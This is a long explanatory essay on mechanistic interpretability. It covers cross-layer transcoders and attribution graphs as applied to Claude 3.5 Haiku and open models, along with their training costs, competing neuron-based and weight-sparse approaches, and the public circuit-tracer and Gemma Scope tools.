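Sometimes a family of narrow features describes a single quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it can't see how full a line is the way a person can. It has to track how many characters it has written since the last line break.

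Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents this count as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional space. A family of sparse features divides up the curve, with each feature covering a range of counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

A simple case shows why a sparse network would do this. Each feature has one decoder vector, so on its own it can only produce points along a straight line from the origin and can't follow a curve. Suppose the count moves along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as a line of text fills up. Two features with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) could reproduce every point exactly, but both would be active almost all the time. The sparsity penalty is lower if only one feature is active, so training favours giving each stretch of the curve its own feature.

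| Features along the quarter circle | Typically active at once | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, at 0° and 90°, used together | 2 | 0% |
| 4, one every 30° | 1 | 6.7% |
| 10, one every 10° | 1 | 0.8% |

With one active feature, the error is largest halfway between two neighbours. At 15° from the nearest feature, it is sin²(15°), or 6.7% of the vector's squared length. A larger network can divide the curve among more features, which lowers the error but makes each feature narrower. The "during" features also became less general in larger CLTs, although nobody has shown that they lie on a curve.

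All ten features in the last row describe one number, but an attribution graph would show them as unrelated nodes, with nothing to indicate that the feature at 20° lies between those at 10° and 30°. A researcher might find a long list of features for different character counts, with many edges between them, and miss that the model is doing something fairly simple. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model adds up token lengths to move along the curve, and attention heads then "twist" such curves as part of the computation that leads to the line break.

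The Neuronpedia overview describes the general problem as transcoders "shattering" geometric structure. Transcoders are trained to preserve information, but not the shape in which the model stores it. Addition may be another example. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations, while attribution graphs of the same task show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. The two accounts may be compatible. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show high- and low-precision versions of the same method, but they also found important features, such as one for sums starting with 95, that the trigonometric account doesn't describe well.

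Studying the curve directly gives a much shorter explanation of line breaking than listing features would. This doesn't yet fix the graphs in general, because researchers first have to recognise that a set of features belongs together and then work out the geometry for that task. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same line-wrapping task to open models and reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks. It also finds that some automatically written descriptions of position features are wrong.

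### When the graph is too big to summarise

Feature splitting also makes the graphs larger, and so does repetition. The same feature is often active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar edges each time, and each occurrence gets its own node. Full graphs also contain the "boring" nodes that the published diagrams leave out. Researchers have to work through all these nodes to reach the part they want to understand, so reading one graph takes considerable time.

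Longer prompts are harder to explain because their graphs have more nodes. At 235 active features per token, a 1,000-token prompt would have about 235,000 feature nodes. If pruning removed nine tenths of them, more than 20,000 would remain. According to the Neuronpedia overview, it is still an open question whether graphs of long texts would be dominated by a few important tokens or spread over many.

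Some of the complexity may be in the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing. If Haiku reaches an answer through dozens of small contributions, a perfect graph would include all of them and might still not satisfy a researcher. We can't tell how many of the unexplained prompts are like this and how many would become clear with better tools.

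### Why a finding stays tied to its prompt

Researchers could avoid reading a new graph for every prompt if they knew how features interact in general. The CLT seems to offer this, because part of the connection between two features is the same on every input. For a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, this part is the virtual weight:

V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t

As in the edge weights, the sum runs over s's decoder vectors for the layers before t's, and e_t is t's encoder vector. In the toy model, the edge from feature A to feature C is 2 and A's activation is 2, so the virtual weight is 2/2 = 1.

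On a real prompt, an edge also includes what attention heads carry from s to t, which depends on where they attend. The virtual weight leaves this out. To include it, researchers would need a separate weight for every head, and eventually for chains of heads, and would also need to know where each head attends and when.

The larger problem is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. Suppose the stream had 4,000 dimensions and the vectors pointed in random directions. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 would typically be about 0.016 in size, but among 10 million pairs the largest would be above 0.08. Such accidental connections are harmless if the features are never active on the same text, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove them. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest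 virtual weights of a feature in 18L for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

To filter out these accidents, they take into account how often the features are active together. Their corrected weight is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA_st = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation there. It is zero if the two are never active together. For the game feature, this removed many of the unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

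The following invented numbers show how the correction works and where it fails.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Related, sometimes active with the target | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Almost unconnected, but usually active with the target | 0.05 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Reliably switches the target off | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

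The first row shows the kind of interference that TWERA is meant to remove. In the third row, TWERA ranks a tiny weight above a real connection because the two features it links occur in the same texts. Ameisen and colleagues saw this often in their data. They conclude that TWERA relies heavily on which features occur together, and that it changes the ranking in ways that go beyond removing interference.

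The last row is arguably worse. If one feature always keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so TWERA discards their connection as if it were accidental. "Known answer" features that completely suppress "can't answer" would be missing from the view across prompts for the same reason that "can't answer" is missing from the graph of a single prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues found most general connections hard to understand, even with this correction. They had more success with two-digit addition, where they kept only the features active on the task (2,931 in 18L) and could check each one on every sum. A general account would be most useful for questions about unfamiliar people and for harmful requests, but nobody can list all of those inputs.

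## What did the work cost, and would cheaper methods have served?

Researchers have to train a CLT before they can trace a single prompt, but they can then reuse it for every prompt on that model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the initial cost and effort can be significant, but consider both justified because the resulting circuits are simpler and easier to interpret.

### Computing time

Ameisen and colleagues trained the largest CLT for 18L on about 3 billion tokens and the largest one for Haiku on about 16 billion. They haven't published the total computing time for either. They do estimate the cost for two open Google models, in hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI:

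| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

These estimates assume that the chips run at half their theoretical speed. Eight H100s would need a little over a day for the smaller CLT and 20 days for the larger one.

We can make a very rough estimate for Haiku from the second row. Haiku's largest CLT had six times as many features as the one in that row and trained on a little over five times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same number of layers and the same width as Gemma 2 9B, training would have taken about 32 times as long, or about 120,000 H100 hours. That would cost $360,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.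 The estimate also covers only one run, and the researchers trained a series of CLTs for Haiku, starting at 300,000 features. They lengthened training almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features nearly quadrupled the computation.

Simpler dictionaries can also take a lot of computation if a lab trains enough of them. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for the Gemma 2 models, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. This took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 needed about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so the SAEs took about nine times the estimate for the Gemma 2 9B CLT. The comparison is loose because the SAEs cover every layer and sublayer of two models and selected layers of a third.

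### Why a CLT has so many parameters

Most of a CLT's cost comes from its decoders. Every feature has one encoder vector in either design, but a PLT feature has a single decoder vector, while a CLT feature has one for each layer it writes to. In a model with L layers and F features per layer, the numbers of decoder vectors are

PLTs: F × L

CLT: F × (L + (L − 1) + … + 1) = F × L(L + 1)/2

The CLT therefore has (L + 1)/2 times as many, or about half the number of layers.

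Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. With 2 million features, the encoders of either PLTs or a CLT have 2 million × 2,304 parameters, or about 4.6 billion. The decoders of PLTs add another 4.6 billion, while those of a CLT add 13.5 times as many, or 62 billion. The CLT then has about 67 billion parameters in total, roughly 25 times as many as Gemma 2 2B.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For 67 billion parameters and a billion tokens, this gives 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the estimate in the table.

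### Why the network can become the bottleneck

A CLT of this size doesn't fit into the memory of one H100. Ameisen and colleagues divide the features among many accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips. They process each batch of tokens in four steps:

1. Each accelerator receives the residual stream vectors and the true MLP outputs.
2. It computes what its own features contribute to the reconstructions.
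3. The accelerators add up their contributions over the network, so that each of them has the complete reconstructions. This operation is called an all-reduce.
4. Each accelerator compares the complete reconstructions with the true outputs and adjusts its own features.

In the toy case from the earlier sections, feature A could be on one accelerator and feature C on another. At layer 2, A contributes (0, 1) and C contributes (4, 0), while the true MLP output is (5, 1). Neither accelerator can compute the error until they have added the two contributions to get (4, 1).

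A CLT needs more accelerators than a set of PLTs with the same number of features, but each accelerator does no more arithmetic per batch. This is because the amount of arithmetic depends on how many parameters an accelerator holds, and the researchers reserve the same share of memory for parameters in both designs.

Network traffic, however, grows with the number of layers. Accelerators training a PLT for one layer only have to add up one output vector per token, while those training a CLT have to add up one for every layer. For Gemma 2 2B, at two bytes per number, the output vectors take about 4.6 kilobytes per token for one layer and 120 kilobytes for all 26. The accelerators may therefore be waiting for data much of the time, and Ameisen and colleagues advise anyone training CLTs to spend more time optimising the network operations.

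The researchers also have to store a lot of data, because they run the original model beforehand and load its saved activations from a distributed file system during training. For Gemma 2 2B, the inputs and outputs of all the MLP layers over a billion tokens would take up about 240 terabytes at two bytes per number. The researchers shuffle the tokens individually so that each batch mixes tokens from many texts. Results were significantly worse without shuffling, though the researchers think a partial shuffle might work just as well.

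Google DeepMind had similar difficulties with its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that dictionaries spanning several layers were harder to train and evaluate than single-layer ones, and that the size of the input batches grew in proportion to the number of layers.

### Savings that Anthropic didn't try

Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation needed for training that they didn't implement. The most obvious is to skip the arithmetic for inactive features. Their code multiplies the decoder vectors of all features, although nearly all features have an activation of zero on any given token. Sparse arithmetic could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but the encoders would still have to compute a score for every feature to determine which are active.

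The researchers train JumpReLU in a way that also sends small corrections to inactive features, and sparse arithmetic would drop these. They think losing them may not matter, or that they could use a different function, but they haven't tested either. Faster arithmetic would also make network bandwidth more likely to limit training speed.

To reduce the traffic, they suggest giving each accelerator a slice of every decoder vector, for example the first hundred numbers of each, and having it compute the error for that slice alone. The accelerators would then only need to exchange data on which features are active and how strongly, instead of adding up complete output vectors. For Gemma 2 2B, this could mean sending a few hundred numbers per token instead of about 60,000.

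The third idea would change the CLT itself. All features might be able to share one linear transformation from each layer to each later one, instead of each having a separate decoder vector for every later layer. For Gemma 2 2B, this would reduce the decoders from 62 billion parameters to about 6 billion. The researchers guess that this might preserve most of a CLT's benefits. If so, a CLT could be trained with much less compute than estimated.

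### People and reading time

Both of Anthropic's papers list the same 27 authors. The methods paper marks eight of them as core contributors, and Lindsey and colleagues name Jack Lindsey as the lead contributor to the companion paper. The methods paper's contribution statement divides the work into six areas:

- developing the methodology
- infrastructure and tooling
- the interactive graph interface
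- case studies
- writing and review
- support and leadership

The software was thus a substantial part of the project, separate from the study of Haiku's behaviour.

The work also relied on other teams at Anthropic. The pretraining and finetuning teams trained Haiku and 18L, and the systems team supported the computing cluster. Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein developed the model with the hidden goal, and another colleague trained SAEs on it. An outside group couldn't have repeated the work on Haiku, whatever its budget, because training a CLT requires the model's internal activations, which Anthropic doesn't release.

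A commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that the work contained very few new conceptual ideas, and that enough computation and gradual improvement might eventually make the error terms acceptably small. More computation did reduce the errors, but the larger CLTs also had narrower features and were slightly less faithful in the perturbation tests.

Once the CLT exists, the main requirement is people's time. According to Anthropic's summary, it takes "a few hours of human effort" to understand the circuits, even for prompts of tens of words. Suppose each prompt takes three hours. If only a quarter of prompts give a satisfying explanation and the failures take just as long, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours.

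Attribution graphs are hard to interpret partly because a feature usually receives many small inputs, so what activated it is hard to state briefly. One feature can also affect another along several paths, some of which promote it while others suppress it. Anthropic concludes in its summary that scaling to the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning will require better methods and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results.

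Generating the graphs isn't free either. Ameisen and colleagues used only 260 prompts to evaluate their graphs because of the expense.

### Per-layer transcoders for the same money

The table compares training costs for Gemma 2 2B with a billion training tokens. The PLT figures follow from the same rule of thumb.

| Units | Number of units | Parameters to train | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT features | 2 million | 67 billion | about 210 |
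| PLT features, same number | 2 million | 9 billion | about 30 |
| PLT features, same cost | 14.5 million | 67 billion | about 210 |
| The model's own neurons | 240,000 | none | 0 |

With the same compute, a PLT can thus have about seven times as many features as a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs still did better on some measures and about equally well on others. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which offsets the extra compute each feature requires. They conclude that CLTs are at least as compute-efficient as PLTs, and probably more so.

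This comparison matters because many of the other results match methods by number of features, not by compute. For the 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features has five times as many parameters as PLTs with the same number of features, so some of its advantage in path length and graph scores may come from the extra parameters.

Even when both methods use the same resources, these measures don't show which graphs are more faithful, since a CLT may need fewer features partly because it skips steps. Ameisen and colleagues accept that another group might find PLTs easier or less resource-intensive, and they expect such a group to get interesting results too.

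Skip transcoders are a cheap improvement on PLTs. They add a linear transformation of the MLP's input to the output of the features:

output = (sum of the active features' decoder vectors, times their activations) + W_skip · x

The table W_skip has only about 5 million parameters per layer for Gemma 2 2B, which adds less than 2% to the size of the PLTs above. In published tests, adding it improved reconstruction without lowering the features' interpretability scores. However, what passes through W_skip bypasses the features, so a graph can show that one feature influenced another by this route but not what the influence means.

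Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* website lists both skip transcoders and CLTs among the tools for Gemma 3, so researchers don't have to commit to one design.

### Circuits made of raw neurons

Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues expect attribution graphs made of raw neurons to "yield plenty of interesting insights", though they prefer trained features. Arora, Wu and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, make a stronger case for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that neurons looked worse than they are because earlier researchers measured them in the wrong place.

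Those researchers had mostly used the output vector of an MLP layer. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons inside the layer, before the final multiplication, and this alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's importance with one backward pass instead of the ten that the usual method took in their setup. Like an attribution graph, their method takes attention patterns as given and can't explain them.

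They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using sentences whose verb must match the subject, such as "The parents are". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 others. When they kept about 200 neurons and set all the others to their average activations, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before. When they set those 200 to their averages instead, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits made of SAE features were about the same size.

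The researchers then repeated the Dallas study on the chat version of the same model. The method found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed the same six groups as in the Haiku study, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a group's activations changed the answer as expected for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

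So a CLT doesn't seem to have been necessary for this example. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. Some neurons also fit their group only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues report similar results on three other tasks.

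Describing the neurons also took work. An earlier project had used a language model to write 20 descriptions of each neuron and kept the one that best predicted when the neuron was active. Researchers studying a new model would need to repeat this or interpret the neurons themselves.

Ameisen and colleagues prefer trained features to neurons because neurons are often interpretable only when strongly active. To test neurons, they set all weaker activations to zero, leaving only the interpretable ones. This damaged the model's behaviour much more than replacing the MLPs with transcoders did. They also point out that a model's neurons are fixed, whereas researchers can choose how many features a transcoder has.

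Arora and colleagues object that this was the wrong comparison, because Ameisen and colleagues could have kept their tracing method and used all the neurons in place of CLT features, without a threshold. Arora's group argues that any new kind of trained feature should have to beat this baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski lend that argument some support by arguing that many transcoder features are effectively neurons.

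I think both sides are right about what they tested. A few hundred neurons can control a behaviour even if nobody can say what some of them represent at their usual strength. Arora and colleagues show that neurons are good for finding which parts of a model matter, but this doesn't make those parts easy to understand. They also compared neurons with SAEs, not CLTs, so their results don't show that neurons and CLTs would give equally good graphs.

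Using neurons doesn't save much reading time, either. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to keep over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since developed an automated way to group and describe them.

### Models trained with few connections

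Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could without stopping it from doing the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar pretraining loss.

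The circuits were enough to do the tasks, and removing only the circuits made performance much worse. These tests are stricter than those Anthropic applied to its simplified diagrams. The graph also consists of the model's own weights, so it doesn't rely on a trained substitute that may behave differently from the model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights in a sparse model that writes code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the small dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the researchers' checks, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

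This approach requires training a new model, which may be less capable than a dense one. It therefore couldn't have replaced the work on Haiku, which Anthropic had already trained and released. It could be useful for studying how language models can solve a task in principle, or for building models meant to be inspected.

The OpenAI researchers also propose a way to connect sparse and dense models. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors at each stage. The training rewards accurate predictions even when a text passes through a mixture of sparse and dense layers. If this worked for a model like Haiku, researchers could read the sparse model's circuits to learn about the dense one. But the sparse model would be a substitute, as a CLT is, so researchers would have to intervene in the dense model to check whether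 it works the same way.

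## What was released to the public, and how is it used?

Few groups can pay to train a CLT for a large model, so most people who want to draw attribution graphs depend on code and transcoders that others have released. In March 2025, in the first of two release stages, Anthropic published the two papers with interactive versions of their graphs, along with the viewer. Readers could explore the graphs of Haiku and 18L, but there was no public program for computing new ones.

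The second stage followed on 29 May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes the graphs for open-weight models, and a Neuronpedia page where anyone can generate them in a web browser. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library through the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web interface. The first supported models were Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

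The first version used only PLTs, so outsiders still lacked the type of transcoder Anthropic had used for its findings. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced CLT support that August, along with trained CLTs for both models. According to the Neuronpedia overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the research group EleutherAI had by then released a separate library, Attribute, and Goodfire had written an internal version. With three implementations, the results are less likely to depend on a mistake in one group's code.

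Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that people had made almost 5,000 graphs with the web interface by 13 June, about two weeks after its launch. The August overview put the total at over 7,000, so most of these graphs date from the first two weeks. The counts don't show how many people used the interface, and they exclude graphs that researchers computed on their own machines.

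### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic did not release Haiku's weights or the CLT it trained for the model. Draye and colleagues note that Anthropic also hasn't released its framework for training CLTs.

Outsiders can examine the published Haiku graphs, which Neuronpedia also hosts. They can compare a feature's label with the texts that activate it and judge whether a grouping of features makes sense. But they can't trace Haiku on a new prompt or repeat an intervention. They also can't see the many unsuccessful attempts, so they can't check Anthropic's estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

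For a while, outsiders with access to Claude 3.5 Haiku could at least test its behaviour, for example by changing the suggested answer in the cosine problem and checking whether the written reasoning changed with it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the model as retired since 19 February 2026, and requests to retired models fail. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates on their platforms. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gave the older Claude 3 Haiku until 23 August 2026, four months longer than Anthropic did, so 3.5 Haiku may also have remained available for longer on those platforms.

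Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point. For now, independent researchers can test the method on open models, but those tests can't show whether a particular claim about Haiku was right.

### The Dallas prompt, step by step

Hanna and colleagues demonstrate the library by repeating the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The same steps apply to other prompts.

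On Neuronpedia, the user picks a model and transcoders from menus. In Python, the user gives the names of the model and of the repository that contains the transcoders on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For this demonstration, Hanna and colleagues chose a CLT with 2.5 million features.

**Computing the graph.** The user enters a prompt, here "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the program computes the graph's edges, which takes a few seconds on Neuronpedia. The program needs only one prompt, whereas earlier software for finding feature circuits needed a set of examples and a measure of the behaviour under study. By default, the graph shows what contributes to the most likely next tokens, but the user can choose another target, such as the difference between the logits of two tokens.

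To prune a graph, the user sets how much of the influence to keep, and the program applies Anthropic's pruning algorithm. The annotated Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues link to has a node threshold of 60%, lower than the default of 80%. The lower threshold makes the graph easier to read but leaves out more of the computation.

In Anthropic's viewer, the user can pin important nodes to a smaller diagram and group them by holding G while clicking. The linked graph has six features in its "Texas" group, five in "capital" and four in a group for naming a capital city.

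Unlike a local installation, Neuronpedia also supplies feature labels written by a language model. These can vary with the labelling method. Lin reports that Neuronpedia's older method described one feature in the capital-city group (number 5943 in layer 21 of Google's transcoders) as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer method, which also considers the tokens that a feature promotes, labelled it "cities". Lin warns that the newer labels may miss subtle patterns across longer texts, though he hadn't yet found an example.

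The feature's number also suggests that the linked graph was made with Google's PLTs. If so, it isn't the CLT graph described in the paper, and a reader would have to compute a new graph to repeat the demonstration exactly.

Hanna and colleagues made a second graph, for the Oakland prompt, and found "California" features in it. They then intervened on the Dallas prompt, multiplying the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and setting those of the "California" features to ten times their original values. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, which they chose because it was late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. The table shows the five most likely next tokens before and after the change.

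| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | not in the top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Texas | 4.1% | not in the top five |
| Fort | 3.6% | not in the top five |

The probabilities of "not" and "the" barely changed, so the intervention seems to have replaced the state without disrupting the whole prediction. "San" is probably the start of another Californian city's name. These results support the idea that Gemma uses an intermediate Texas step, although they again required strong changes to the features. The prompt in the paper's chart is "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", so the first wording may produce different percentages.

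The library uses iterative patching by default. A user who wants the kind of test Ameisen and colleagues prefer has to request constrained patching, as Hanna and colleagues did here.

The library can also keep an intervention active while the model writes several words. Gemma normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Spanish features throughout the text, Gemma continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

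Users of the web interface can run simpler interventions without code. They pin at least one node, click "Steer" and choose a strength. Lin shows three of these interventions on the Dallas graph:

| Change | Gemma's answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Suppress "Texas" | Albany |
| Add a "California" feature | Sacramento |

All three answers are what we would expect if Gemma finds the state first and then its capital. It names the state when the "capital" step is removed, and Albany, the capital of New York, when "Texas" is removed. Lin considers this "pretty strong evidence" for the proposed circuit but not proof.

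Users can share a diagram by sending its link, because the web address contains the graph's pinned nodes, groups and group labels. A program can also read the groups from the address to set up an intervention. Users can upload graphs made with other software if the files pass a format check, as Goodfire did with a graph for GPT-2 small.

The shared format has allowed others to build on the graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Michael J. Kenney that loads any compatible graph and uses a technique from systems biology to look for small recurring patterns of connections.

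### Fitting the computation onto one GPU

A transcoder set is often much larger than the model it describes. The CLT in the Dallas demonstration has about 78 billion decoder parameters, by the arithmetic used for the cost estimates above. At two bytes each, they would take up about 156 gigabytes, compared with about 5 for Gemma 2 2B itself.

Hanna and colleagues leave the decoders on disk and load them onto the GPU only when the program needs them. A feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing, so its decoder vectors aren't needed. The program therefore uses about as much GPU memory as the original model does, but the file format has to allow fast reading.

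To save time, the program processes the backward passes in batches, 256 at a time by default.

Long prompts remain a problem. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and the table of edges has a row and a column for each node, so doubling the prompt makes the table about four times as large. Users can limit the number of feature nodes, but this makes the graph less complete. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it limited prompts for that model to 64 tokens.

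Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work on feature circuits had covered models only up to 2 billion. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. The free version of Google Colab, a service that provides GPUs through the browser, can run the whole demonstration for Gemma 2 2B.

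### Which models can be traced now?

The documentation for version 0.5.0, also by Hanna and colleagues, lists more models than the original release supported:

| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | From Google's first Gemma Scope | Two, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | One |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | None listed |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes | None listed |
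| GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI | None listed | One |

The documentation lists the Decode Research repository as the one to cite, but the package for this version comes from a different GitHub account. Anyone who needs to reproduce a result should record which copy they installed.

The library has two ways of running a model. The default is fast but supports only some types of model. The alternative, NNSight, supports most models on Hugging Face, including Gemma 3, but it is experimental and slower, and it needs more memory. The extra memory matters most for the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 3 27B takes 54 gigabytes before the program has loaded any transcoders, which is more than the 40 gigabytes that Hanna and colleagues recommend for larger models.

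Users can also add their own transcoders. They upload the weights, a file that specifies where in the model each transcoder reads and writes, and the texts that most strongly activate each feature. If the weights are in an unusual format, users may have to write a short function to load them. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced support for per-layer transcoders (PLTs) that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features per token, including a set trained at Meta.

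Neuronpedia's web interface covers fewer models than the library. Hanna and colleagues name Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B as models it covers. The site also offers OpenMOSS graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs mark attention units with triangles and list the pairs of features that contribute most to where each unit attends. The standard graphs don't explain where attention units attend, so users of the site can investigate this only on the small Qwen3-1.7B model.

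### Google's transcoders for Gemma

Google DeepMind trained many of the transcoders that outsiders use. Its first Gemma Scope release supplied the Gemma 2 2B per-layer transcoders for the original version of circuit-tracer. On 19 December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total, including those in the sparse autoencoders.

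The *Gemma Scope 2* paper describes transcoders for every layer of the base models and the versions tuned for chat. The transcoders come with and without skip connections, under a licence that permits reuse with attribution. CLTs are available only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. To save computation on these CLTs, the researchers started from features they had already trained for single layers and left out later features that closely resembled earlier ones.

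Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends building attribution graphs with the transcoders that have skip connections, which it calls "strictly beneficial". For large models, it suggests using 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000, because the graphs can otherwise require a great deal of computation.

The Neuronpedia overview by Lindsey and colleagues reports less benefit from skip connections. On GPT-2, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, they gave some advantage overall, though less than CLTs did. Google's recommendation may still be right for Gemma 3.

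Google's interpretability team also says it has made fundamental research on SAEs and similar tools a lower priority. It still hopes others will find the transcoders useful, but may not produce a similar set for every future Gemma model.

### Training a new CLT

Researchers who want a CLT for another model have to train it themselves. EleutherAI's training library, which Lin announced in August 2025, is designed for groups with few GPUs. CLT-Forge, which Draye and colleagues released under the MIT licence in March 2026, lets users train CLTs, label their features, and compute and view graphs. It uses circuit-tracer for the graphs and interventions.

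As a demonstration, they trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers, or about a million in total. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours. At the $3 per H100 hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $400.

The rule of thumb behind Ameisen and colleagues' compute estimates gives only about 20 H100 hours for a CLT of this size. The chips evidently ran more slowly than those estimates assume, perhaps partly because of time spent loading data and exchanging it between chips. A group training a new CLT will probably need several times as many H100 hours as the rule predicts.

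CLT-Forge includes one of the optimizations that Ameisen and colleagues suggested but did not implement. Once few enough features are active, it switches to a method that skips the decoders of inactive features. For a CLT this wide, that method becomes faster when the number of active features falls to about 100, which happened a third of the way through training in the Llama run.

The library also compresses the saved activations. Draye and colleagues report that this reduced storage for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to around 4. However, the compression introduces an error of 12.5%, so the CLT trains on slightly inaccurate copies of the activations.

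Draye and colleagues believe CLT-Forge is the first open-source implementation to train CLTs on a model with a billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the August 2025 release, which included EleutherAI's training library and CLTs for the same Llama model. CLT-Forge's clearer contribution is to put the whole process into one package and document the resources a run requires. Draye and colleagues still consider CLTs resource-intensive to train and analyse, and they list releasing CLTs for larger models as future work.

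## What have other researchers found with the method on open-weight models?

Outside groups can't trace Haiku, so they have looked for its mechanisms in open-weight models. The Neuronpedia overview by Lindsey and colleagues reports that this work reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the graph for the Dallas question again contains both a route through Texas and a shortcut that bypasses it. The graphs generally make sense, though some parts are missing or uninterpretable. The behaviours are often less "exciting" than Haiku's because the models are small. Several of the overview's authors developed the method or its tools, so it isn't an independent assessment.

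Some of the graphs cover behaviours that the Haiku study didn't. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can mean that the suspect changed the file, or that the suspect changed and something then happened to the file. Llama 3.2 1B has features for where a clause ends and for which word is its subject, and altering these features changes how the model continues the sentence.

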